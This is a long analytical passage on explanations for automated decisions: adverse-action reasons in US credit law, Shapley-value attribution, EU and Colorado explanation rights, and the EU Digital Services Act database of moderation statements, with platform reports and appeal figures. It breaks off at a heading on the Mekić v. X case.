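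Suppose a model with the same pass mark of 200 gives a reference applicant 220 points. The refused applicant differs from him in three ways: she has recently applied for credit several times, she uses most of her card limits, and her income varies from month to month. The recent applications lower her score by 12 points. Neither high card use nor an irregular income lowers it alone, but together they lower it by 30. Her score is 220 − 12 − 30, or 178.

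One method starts with the reference applicant and replaces his characteristics with hers one at a time, and another does the reverse, starting with her. A third, which uses *Shapley values* from game theory, changes the characteristics one after another in every possible order and averages the results. Changing card use lowers the score by 30 points in the half of the orders where it comes after income and has no effect in the other half, so the average reduction is 15 points.

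| Method | Recent applications | High card use | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the reference applicant one of her characteristics | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over every order (Shapley values) | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Replace one of her characteristics with his | 12 | 30 | 30 |

Under the first method, recent applications are the only reason for the refusal. Yet if she had made none, she would have scored 190 and the lender would still have refused her. Either lower card use or a steady income would have brought her score to 208 and got her the loan, but the first method gives both zero.

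The reasons also depend on the reference applicant. If he had an irregular income too, he would still score 220, because an irregular income does not lower the score when card use is low. All three methods would then assign 30 points to her card use, and irregular income would drop off the list because both applicants would have one.

The CFPB's commentary doesn't settle which of these answers a lender should give. It accepts any method that produces results substantially similar to its two comparisons with averages, but both comparisons assume that each factor has its own points.

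Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, objects that Shapley values, like LIME, only approximate a complex model. He would allow fully automated decisions only from models simple enough to trace. Approximation is a problem when a model has hundreds of inputs, because software can try only a small sample of the possible orders. But the Shapley values in this example are exact and the methods still disagree, so even with unlimited computing power, a lender would have to choose a method and a reference applicant.

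That choice leaves room for abuse. A lender could try several methods and keep the one that names the least embarrassing factors, and an auditor who repeated the calculation would find nothing wrong. It would help to require lenders to commit to a method and reference group before they score anyone. An auditor could also rerun the model with each stated reason changed. In this case, that would show that the number of recent applications did not decide the outcome.

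### Acting on one reason at a time

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticise both American refusal notices and *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change in the applicant's data that would have led to approval. They argue that both treat a model's inputs as if a person could change one without changing the others.

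An applicant often can't improve one factor in her credit score without worsening another. If she moves to a better-paid job, her income rises but her time with her employer resets to zero. If she takes out a loan to pay off her credit cards, her card balances fall but her file shows a recent application for credit. Whether the change helps depends on the sum of these effects, which a list of separate reasons doesn't show.

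Software that looks for the easiest change also needs some way to compare, for example, another $5,000 of income with another year at the same address. One approach measures each change against how much applicants vary on that factor. Barocas and colleagues point out that this variation is a poor guide to how hard a change would be for a particular person. One applicant may be able to get an extra $5,000 by phoning a manager, while another may need a second job. Taking the second job might also make a parent lose her housing benefit, which the lender's data would not show.

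The advice may also go out of date. If the lender retrains its model before the applicant reapplies, she can do everything the notice implied and be refused again. Researchers have since formally tested whether acting on a reason works, using benefit refusals explained by language models.

Barocas and colleagues also see a problem in the lender's power to choose which explanations to give, since a refusal usually has many true ones. To pick the most useful, the lender would have to know about the applicant's family, health and plans, which she may prefer to keep private. Without that information, it will probably pick whatever is convenient or profitable for itself.

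This critique is more damaging to recourse than to disclosure. A notice that names the age of a car may be useless as advice but still reveal a factor that a regulator or journalist would want to ask about. To improve recourse, a lender could let refused applicants try several changes at once in an online calculator that runs the real model. This would show how changes combine, but not how difficult or expensive they would be for the applicant, and it would make the model easier to game.

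### Whether the notices help anyone

The duty is old, but there is little direct evidence about it, and the best studies concern credit reports and scores rather than the reasons for a refusal. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports. About one in five got a report changed after disputing an error, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category as a result. A notice that prompts refused applicants to check their credit reports could therefore help a meaningful minority of them.

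*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Borrowers reminded that they could look up their credit score were slightly less likely to fall behind on their payments. Neither study shows whether specific reasons work better than a refusal without reasons. An American lender can't legally test that by withholding reasons, but it could add the size of each shortfall to a random half of its notices and compare how many applicants in each half later qualify for a loan.

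Notices are probably better at revealing errors in an applicant's file than faults in the model. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant whose notice cites her rental history learns what the model used, but not whether it turns down reliable tenants from one ethnic group more often than equally reliable tenants from another. Finding that out requires comparing thousands of applicants.

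### Federal changes since 2025

Regulation B used to support challenges based on that kind of comparison. Under its "effects test", a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, without proof that the lender meant to discriminate. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the CFPB removed the test effective 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, traces the deleted text to 1977 in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and that the courts, not the CFPB, ultimately decide what the Act means. For now, an applicant who suspects a proxy still gets her notice but has a weaker legal basis for using it in a challenge.

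The CFPB had already withdrawn 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including two circulars on credit refusals. The first, from 2022, stopped lenders from using a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a refusal. The second dealt with the sample notices in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. Compliance Alliance reproduces its conclusion that a lender may not rely on the checklist if the reasons there "do not specifically and accurately indicate" the principal reasons for the refusal.

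The duty still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, so a lender whose model can't supply accurate reasons is not exempt. NCLC (2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, and the CFPB has left open whether it will restore any of them.

The withdrawal makes boilerplate reasons easier to defend. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation's appendix, "proper use" of the sample notices satisfies the duty to give reasons. Suppose a model marks an applicant down because of where she shops, and the lender ticks "income insufficient" because it is the closest reason on the list. That can hardly be proper use, since the commentary requires accuracy, but the lender no longer faces a circular on that exact point.

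### The Austrian phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the operator turned her down because her credit standing was too poor according to an automated assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells such scores. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked the firm how it had reached its result.

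She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 governs decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither provided this information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The Administrative Court of Vienna then asked the EU's Court of Justice exactly what the firm had to disclose.

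Dun & Bradstreet had not itself refused the contract, but an earlier ruling prevented it from using that as a defence. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. Without this rule, the company that refused the customer could say it did not know the logic behind the score, and the company that knew the logic could say it had refused nobody.

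In February 2025 the Court ruled that the firm had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" well enough for CK to see what information about her had gone into the score and what part it had played, and to challenge the decision. The phrase "length of residence" alone satisfies Regulation B but would probably fail the Court's standard because it doesn't explain how the data counted. However, CK had to request an explanation, while American applicants receive their reasons, or notice of their right to them, without asking.

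A formula isn't enough because the GDPR requires the information to be concise and easy to understand. Few people could learn anything from the millions of numbers inside a neural network, and the Court held that a description of every computational step would not be intelligible enough either. The table of points for a simple scorecard would be useful because an applicant could add up her own score, but she would still need the pass mark and an explanation in plain language.

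The Court suggested that a firm might tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data. Such counterfactual explanations have the weaknesses that Barocas and colleagues identified. In the example with combined effects, the lender could truthfully mention either card use or irregular income. A freelancer would find the first far more helpful, but the judgment doesn't oblige the lender to choose it.

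The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an after-the-fact explanation that is merely plausible, but they don't require the justification that Górski wants. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a firm can comply on paper without helping the consumer understand. CK can now demand to know how her data affected her score, but the ruling gives her no right to a justification for using the data that way.

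Firms that sell scores usually object that their methods are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a firm that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't simply exempt trade secrets from the right of access. The rule is fair to both sides, but few people would spend years litigating over a phone contract, as CK did.

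### Newer European rights and proposed changes

Borrowers in the EU have had a stronger right since 20 November 2026, when the revised Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. The right covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. A phone contract like CK's isn't normally a credit agreement, so customers in her position still have to rely on the GDPR.

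Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It adds little in lending, where the directive takes precedence, but it could matter more in recruitment. If a manager rejects a candidate partly because of a software ranking, the software hasn't made the decision alone, and the GDPR right may not apply.

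Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the AI Act's original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. The postponement clause did not mention Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems, but delaying the definition could leave Article 86 with few systems to apply to.

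The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR at the same time. One would make clear that a firm may leave a decision about a contract entirely to software even if a person could have made it. Another would let firms refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The second would be more serious for someone like CK, because the right to have a score explained is part of the right of access. A firm might argue that she wanted the phone contract and was not really concerned about her data.

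### Colorado's law for 2027

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers decisions about credit, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits when software materially influences the outcome.

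Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives a company 30 days after an unfavourable decision to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The company must also explain how to find out which system it used and what types of personal data went into that system. The person can have inaccurate data corrected, though not a prediction or a score, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. Nevada has publicly promised its claimants less than this.

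The statute does not expressly require companies to give the principal reasons for a decision. The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 did require specific reasons and, according to the law firm Ogletree, treated a company as non-compliant if it could not explain them accurately. The draft would have restored in Colorado roughly what the CFPB's circulars had made explicit, and applied it to far more than credit. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted final rules, which extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a human review.

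Colorado's law may add little work for lenders, because a federal refusal notice is enough if it also meets the state's requirements. The law protects trade secrets more than EU law does. A company may withhold them if it tells the consumer that it is withholding something, and the statute doesn't require it to show the information to a neutral authority first.

Only the attorney general, not consumers, can enforce these duties. His office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticises this promise on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce because it doesn't bind future enforcement. The promise should worry applicants too, because a lender that uses a poorly chosen attribution method will usually send out inaccurate reasons unintentionally,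 in notices that look like every other lender's.

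## The EU database of moderation reasons: what the statements say

When an online platform takes down a post, EU law requires it to give the user its reasons and to file a version of them, without personal data, in a public database. Researchers can therefore study the stated reasons for billions of decisions. Outsiders can't easily compare loan refusals in this way, because a lender sends its reasons only to the applicant.

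### What Articles 17 and 24(5) require

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to send a user a statement of reasons when it restricts the user's content or account. Hosting services store information for their users, and include social networks, marketplaces, app stores and cloud storage. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, limiting it to adults and stopping payments to its author.

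Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, list what the statement must contain at a minimum:

- the restriction, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances, including whether the platform acted on a report or on its own initiative
- whether software detected the content or made the decision
- if the platform considers the content illegal, the law it breaks and why
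- if the content breaks the platform's own terms, the relevant term and why
- how the user can contest the decision

Each statement of reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" in the circumstances. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the Act provides no benchmark for this standard, so platforms largely decide how much detail to give. A platform could argue that nobody can write a personal explanation for each of a million removals a day. A user could reply that the software must have detected something in her post, and that the platform could at least tell her what it was.

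Article 24(5) adds a duty to publish the statements. It applies only to online platforms, which are hosting services that spread their users' content to the public. Platforms must submit each statement to the European Commission's database "without undue delay". The Commission opened the database on 25 September 2023 for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The duty has covered other platforms since February 2024.

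A statement in the public database contains less than the notice sent to the user. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database omits the ways to contest a decision because they matter only to the person concerned. The database also omits the moderated content. A user who can see which post the platform removed may learn more from a short notice than a researcher can from the matching record, so studies of the database don't show exactly what users were told.

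### One record, field by field

The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the form that platforms fill in. Take the photograph of a surgical scar that a classifier removed even though the platform's rules exempted medical images. The platform might file this record:

| Field | Entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | Yes |
| Ground | Incompatible with the platform's terms | Yes |
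| Contractual rule | Adult-content policy | Yes, for a breach of terms |
| Why the content breaks the rule | Free text, up to 2,000 characters | Yes, for a breach of terms |
| Category | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions | Yes |
| Keyword | Nudity | No |
| Type of content | Image | Yes |
| Language of content | Blank | No |
| Countries | All EU members | Yes |
| Source | Platform's own initiative | Yes |
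| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully automated | Yes |
| Facts and circumstances | Free text, up to 5,000 characters | Yes |

The record also includes the dates of the post and the restriction, and a reference number that only the platform can match to the photograph. Illegal products are a partial exception, because a platform may add their barcodes.

The ground is either illegal content or content incompatible with the platform's terms. A platform that chooses the second can tick an optional box to say the content was also illegal. The category is one of 16, such as "Self-harm" or "Scams and/or fraud". None is for adult nudity, so this record uses the catch-all.

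The two automation fields show that software found the photograph and removed it without human involvement. No field records the nudity score or the threshold, so the platform can give the cause of the removal only in the free text. It could write that its software had detected a large area of bare skin and that nobody had checked whether the image was medical. The user would then know what to argue. The database would also accept "This content was determined to violate terms of use". Brandes found one real statement in which the facts field contained only "VIDE", the French for "empty".

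### How many statements platforms file

The 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025, or 3.4 million a day, are a small part of the total. In September 2026 the home page of the European Commission's database showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, about 21 million a day. Platforms described 43 percent of these decisions as fully automated. By 16 November the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements, according to Brandes. If that total also covers 180 days, platforms were filing about 26 million a day.

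In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) counted 1.49 billion statements from the database's first 100 days. Google Shopping had filed 68 percent of them, and it still files hundreds of millions a month, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that summarizes the data. The typical statement is therefore about a product listing rather than a political opinion. In November 2023, the reason Google Shopping gave most often was that a shop had put promotional text over a product photograph.

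### What the first statements said

Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements that very large platforms filed over ten days in November 2023. The platforms cited a breach of their own terms in 99.8 percent of the statements and illegal content in 0.2 percent.

Some of the content restricted under platforms' terms may also have been illegal. Terms usually ban much of what the law bans, so a platform can remove a threat or a counterfeit handbag without deciding whether it is illegal. Amazon filed some listings as breaches of its terms even though the rule it cited was a German law on packaging. Terms are also simpler to apply because they can be the same everywhere, while the law varies between countries. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, found a similar preference for uniformity in 439 million statements from eight social media platforms in the database's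 first four months. About 99 percent of the decisions applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area.

The choice of ground affects what the user can argue about. A statute has a public text and courts that interpret it. Kaushal and colleagues point out that a platform can change its terms on its own at any time, which makes its removals harder to predict.

The free text in these early statements was mostly boilerplate. The table shows what some platforms entered as the facts and circumstances of each decision.

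| Platform | Share of all statements | Facts and circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | 52.2% | A standard paragraph on the kinds of information Google considers (99.5% of its statements) |
| TikTok | 17.1% | A standard sentence saying that TikTok acted on its own initiative (98.5% of its statements) |
| Facebook and Instagram | 10.5% | One of two sentences, saying that the content or the account broke the terms of use |
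| AliExpress | 0.5% | Details of the particular product, mostly in Chinese |

Four standard texts therefore filled this field in about 79 percent of the whole sample. Facebook also cited the same rule, section 3.2, for every breach of its terms that it reported. A reason that fits every removal creates little of the commitment Schauer describes. It commits Facebook only to removing posts that break its terms and doesn't help anyone tell which posts do.

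Other fields were sometimes more useful. Google Shopping's standard paragraph is uninformative, but the field for the contractual rule often contained something like "promotional overlay on image", so a shop would know to upload a cleaner photograph. AliExpress told one seller that a product looked too much like another company's logo. A seller who could read that explanation could act on it or dispute it.

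Platforms made little use of the optional fields. In the database's first 100 days, none of the eight social media platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied stated the language of the content, although most could probably detect it automatically. Only Pinterest and X added a second category, and they did so in fewer than 1 in 2,500 of their statements. Four platforms used no keywords at all. YouTube attached a keyword to 83 percent of its statements, but always chose "other" because it had not finished matching its own rules to the keyword list.

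These omissions make the categories hard to compare. At the time, a platform that removed a nude photograph could file it under pornography or under "Scope of platform service", a broad category that included nudity. If one platform reported far more pornography than another, researchers couldn't tell whether its users posted more of it or its staff had chosen a different label.

Eßer and Spanakis (2025) tried to supply the missing detail by testing whether software, including language models, could match TikTok's statements to the most relevant clause of its terms. They also labelled 100 statements by hand. According to Ranucci and colleagues, Eßer and Spanakis concluded that both the statements and the clauses were frequently broad, and that many amounted to catch-all phrases. Better matching can't help much in those cases, because a user who finds the right clause may still not learn what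 was wrong with her post.

### What has changed since 2023

Most of these figures come from the database's first four months, when platforms were still connecting their systems to it. Anyone who wants to recheck them now needs a saved copy, because the Commission's policy is to take the daily files offline after 540 days. By December 2026 it should have withdrawn everything filed before mid-June 2025. The public dashboard keeps data for five years, but only as totals.

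The Commission revised the form on 1 July 2025 to match new templates for platforms' published moderation reports. It added categories such as "Cyber violence" and "Consumer information infringements", renamed "Scope of platform service" as "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and dropped the category for pornography. The fields for keywords and the language of the content are still optional, although Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci had recommended making keywords compulsory.

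The revision may have made some statements less informative. In 2023, Pinterest filed most of its removals under pornography or sexualised content. Adult sexual material is now an optional keyword under the catch-all category. If Pinterest leaves out the keyword, the category is less specific than the one it used before for the same kind of picture.

A later study by Trujillo and colleagues, covering the second half of 2025, found that all eight social media platforms still had problems with the data they reported, including its completeness and consistency. Many faults identified by earlier studies remained. For instance, Facebook and Instagram filed nothing for two days at the end of July, though they caught up on 1 August.

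In the most recent and much smaller study of the wording, Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and several national marketplaces. In 18 statements, nothing in the free text explained why the item broke the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. One statement listed five possible reasons. The exact share is uncertain because a language model did the grading, which Brandes checked, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. With only one statement per platform, the sample also can't show how common such statements are in the whole database. But it suggests that boilerplate isn't confined to the giant platforms that filed first.

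The exceptions in this sample show that a short statement can give users enough information to respond. One said that a browser extension had asked for two named permissions it didn't use, so the developer could remove them or show that the extension needed them. Another told a rental host that it could offer short stays again once it updated its registration details. Neither explanation required the platform to reveal how its software works.

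### Why the catch-all category is so common

Ranucci and colleagues argue that the form is probably part of the reason statements are vague, because every breach of a specific rule in a platform's terms is also a breach of the terms in general. The usual explanation is that platforms do as little as they can get away with.

A marketplace that bans the sale of knives and removes a listing for one could choose the category "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" or "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which has its own keyword for goods that the platform doesn't permit. Both descriptions are true, and the form has no rule for choosing between them. The catch-all may be safer for the marketplace, since a regulator would find it harder to prove wrong.

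Other decisions fit only the catch-all category because they enforce terms on matters such as who may open an account and how sellers must prove their identity. A marketplace has to use it, for example, when it suspends a seller who hasn't sent in her documents. Ranucci and colleagues propose adding a compulsory field for the kind of rule, which would distinguish a missing document from a dangerous product.

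The published form alone establishes this overlap. Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort platforms' terms into the categories, but its sorting matched a human reader's too poorly to add much support. They also cite the 99.8 percent figure as the share of statements in the catch-all category, but Kaushal and colleagues measured the ground, a separate field. A platform can give its terms as the ground and still choose "Self-harm" as the category. The database's home page ranks the catch-all as the most common category but doesn't give its share.

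The argument explains the vague categories better than the vague free text. A marketplace that has to use the catch-all category can still use the 2,000 characters of free text to say that the listing was for a knife. AliExpress filled in the same form as Facebook and described individual products. Making more fields compulsory might not help much, because the list of keywords includes "Not captured by any other keyword". A platform could complete a compulsory keyword field without adding any information, as YouTube's early statements show.

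### What researchers learned from thin records

Papaevangelou and Votta accept most of these criticisms but still regard the database as a turning point. Before it existed, outsiders depended largely on the totals platforms chose to publish. Now they can follow individual decisions almost as they happen and investigate their own questions. Papaevangelou and Votta call this "observability". In their data, for example, automated detection tended to go with faster decisions that applied across Europe, while human detection tended to go with slower decisions that applied in particular countries.

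In the database's first 100 days, TikTok imposed 89 percent of its restrictions on the day the content appeared, while YouTube imposed 71 percent more than 30 days afterwards. LinkedIn's moderation activity fell at weekends, probably because fewer moderators were working and fewer people were posting. X reported that it made every decision on the day of the post and without any automation. Trujillo and colleagues considered this very implausible, and it contradicted X's own transparency report.

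Even a statement with little detail can help users by alerting them to a restriction they might never have discovered. A user will probably notice that a video has been removed, but not that TikTok has stopped recommending it. The percentages that Kaushal and colleagues report imply that TikTok filed roughly five million statements in ten days about videos it had excluded from its main feed.

Most of what researchers have learned about speed, automation and geography came from data fields rather than from the reasons. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci used a version of the files without the long free-text fields, because a brief check had suggested that these would not help answer their questions. A law that required platforms to publish a log of their decisions, without reasons, would have supported much of the same research.

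The present database doesn't show whether the decisions were right, and a log wouldn't either. In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) studied 3.52 billion statements from major social media platforms over 20 months. They concluded that the database falls short of its aims, partly because it lacks key data for scrutinising decisions and tracking illegal content. Ranucci and colleagues report that the same study found nearly half of the platforms it analysed added nothing meaningful to the compulsory category.

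The most important item missing from the database is the moderated content itself. A researcher can count the images a platform removed automatically in one day, but can't tell how many of them were medical. Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request further data from very large platforms, and the Commission has suggested using it to obtain the content behind particular statements. Ranucci and colleagues report that such access has not proved reliable.

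## Checking the EU statements against platforms' own reports, appeals and courts

Because the EU database leaves out the moderated content, outsiders can't check whether a particular statement of reasons is true. They can still compare the statements with the same platform's other reports, or look at what happens when a dispute body or court examines a decision.

### Two counts of the same decisions

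The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to publish a transparency report twice a year, with totals for their moderation decisions. The first reports to follow the Commission's standard template cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared these reports with the 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed during those six months.

The main comparison covers restrictions that a platform imposed on its own initiative because content broke its terms. The EU statements and the platform's own reports should give the same number of these restrictions.

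| Platform | Statements in the database (millions) | Decisions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

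Platforms' own reports and the statements they filed with the EU agree to within about 10 percent for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertisements. For users' content, YouTube reported more than 170 times as many decisions as it filed with the EU. TikTok's ratio is smaller, but its gap of almost 90 million decisions is three times as large as YouTube's.

Late filing can't explain much of this. TikTok typically filed its statements two and a half weeks after the decision, so many from late December would have arrived in January. But those would be only about a tenth of six months' decisions, and TikTok's gap is more than a third. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms produce the two sets of figures through partly separate processes and interpret the rules differently in each. X had the worst data in the database but some of the best in its transparency report, which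 suggests that different teams prepared them.

Snapchat probably uses different definitions too. It attributed 1.76 million statements in the database to formal notices of illegal content, but its transparency report counts only 2,961 decisions that followed such notices. It may have filed ordinary complaints from users as legal notices. But relabelling can't explain why its report counts 19.79 million decisions when it filed only 2.45 million statements of any kind.

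A statement missing from the EU database doesn't prove that the platform failed to tell the user. YouTube, for example, may have notified the people whose videos it removed but failed to send copies to the database. Agreement between the database and a platform's own report doesn't prove that either is accurate, because both may come from the same internal log. If Facebook's software records the wrong rule for a removal, the removal still counts in both totals.

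### Whether software made the decision

X marked nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements in the database as involving no automation. As in 2023, it also gave the day the content appeared as the day of the decision. All of these statements concern content that someone had reported as illegal. A team of moderators could handle the volume, about 1,200 statements a day, but it is hard to believe that people noticed, reported and judged practically every item within a day.

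In their EU statements, Facebook and Instagram marked no decision as fully automated, although their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. When Trujillo and colleagues combined partly and fully automated decisions, the figures from Facebook's statements and its report were fairly close. Facebook therefore seems to mark as "partially automated" many decisions that its report counts as automated.

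The difference between full and partial automation matters to users. Someone who believes a moderator looked at her photograph of a surgical scar might argue about what the nudity policy means. If she knew that only software had judged it, she could instead ask for a person to look. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission define both terms more explicitly.

### High accuracy and missed violations

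Platforms must also report how well their automated moderation performs. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 (the share of all items that the software classifies correctly), a precision of 0.96 (the share of its removals that are correct) and a recall of 0.52 (the share of rule-breaking items that it catches).

These figures look contradictory, but they fit together if few posts break the rules. Suppose that software checks a million posts and 1,000 of them break the rules:

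| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes it | 520 | 22 | 542 |
| Software leaves it up | 480 | 998,978 | 999,458 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software catches 520 of the 1,000 violations, so its recall is 0.52. Of its 542 removals, 520 are right, so its precision is 0.96. It makes 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 0.9995, which rounds to 1.00. Software that removed nothing would still have an accuracy of 0.999.

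Accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging how a platform treats the people it restricts. Precision is more useful to them. If 4 percent of Facebook's 171.81 million own-initiative restrictions were wrong by its own standard, it would have made almost seven million mistakes in six months. The true number could be higher, because the platform decides which removals were right, much as the Board of Veterans' Appeals decides which of its errors to count.

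YouTube's figures for users' content are harder to believe. It reported an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015, meaning that its software caught 15 in every 10,000 violations. If software made all 29.95 million own-initiative decisions in YouTube's report, that recall would imply that about 17 billion items broke the rules in half a year. YouTube more likely calculated recall in an unusual way. It reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements.

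The Act requires these figures for each official EU language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

### What successful appeals can show

Users can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the Act, or go to court. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports the Commission's figures for the first two years. Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they resolved.

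Neither percentage is an estimate of how often platforms are wrong. As with veterans' appeals, the people who challenge a decision are not a random sample. Two imaginary platforms with very different error rates can have nearly the same share of successful appeals:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong removals | 20,000 (2%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Share of wrong removals that users appeal | 20% | 4% |
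| Share of correct removals that users appeal | 1% | 1% |
| Appeals | 13,800 | 13,000 |
| Successful appeals | 4,000 (29%) | 4,000 (31%) |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes, but fewer of the people affected appeal, perhaps because its notices don't tell them what they supposedly did wrong. Poor reasons could therefore make a platform's record on appeal look better than it should. Successful appeals still give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, which is at least 50 million unless the platforms were reversing sound decisions.

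Figures from dispute bodies also depend on which disputes they receive. Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, reviewed the content in 2,907 cases between April 2025 and March 2026 and overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The rate was 52 percent when a platform had removed content, about 35 percent when it had suspended an account, and 63 percent when it had refused to remove content a user had reported. Of these decisions, only removals and suspensions require a statement of reasons, so the overall figure, which includes refusals, is a poor guide to whether such statements are sound.

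The overall rate rose to about three quarters in the year to September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The rise could reflect a change in the mix of disputes rather than worse decisions by platforms. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that scams had become the largest group of eligible disputes, and that the Centre ruled against platforms in 86 percent of the cases about scams they had left online.

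### Disputes without the disputed content

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, decides most cases without seeing what the platform restricted. It asks the platform for the content and may rule for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. It made 7,378 default decisions in the year to March 2026, 72 percent of the total. Because the platforms failed to defend their decisions in these cases, the rulings don't show that those decisions were wrong.

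User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors work for User Rights, explains that missing information also affects this figure. Of the disputes about restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, User Rights decided 66 percent without a full review, nearly all in the user's favour.

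Account suspensions are the hardest decisions to check. More than 5,000 eligible users asked Appeals Centre Europe to review a suspension, but by the end of March 2026 it had received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of these cases. The centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and they sometimes reply that they can't find it, which leaves them unable to show that the stated reason for the suspension was true.

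The bodies can correct a mistake when the platform cooperates. Meta removed a Czech photographer's nude picture even though the nipples were blurred, as its rules required. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the picture and disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored it about three months after the complaint. Platforms must engage with these rulings in good faith, but they don't have to follow them. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13 percent.

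The bodies' funding also raises doubts, because platforms pay them whether or not the user wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this rewards the bodies for handling many cases rather than handling them well. A body with a reputation for favouring users would probably attract more cases, though this doesn't show that the bodies do favour them. A second body could re-examine a random sample of rulings without knowing the original results, which would help show how reliable the rulings are.

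### Mekić v. X

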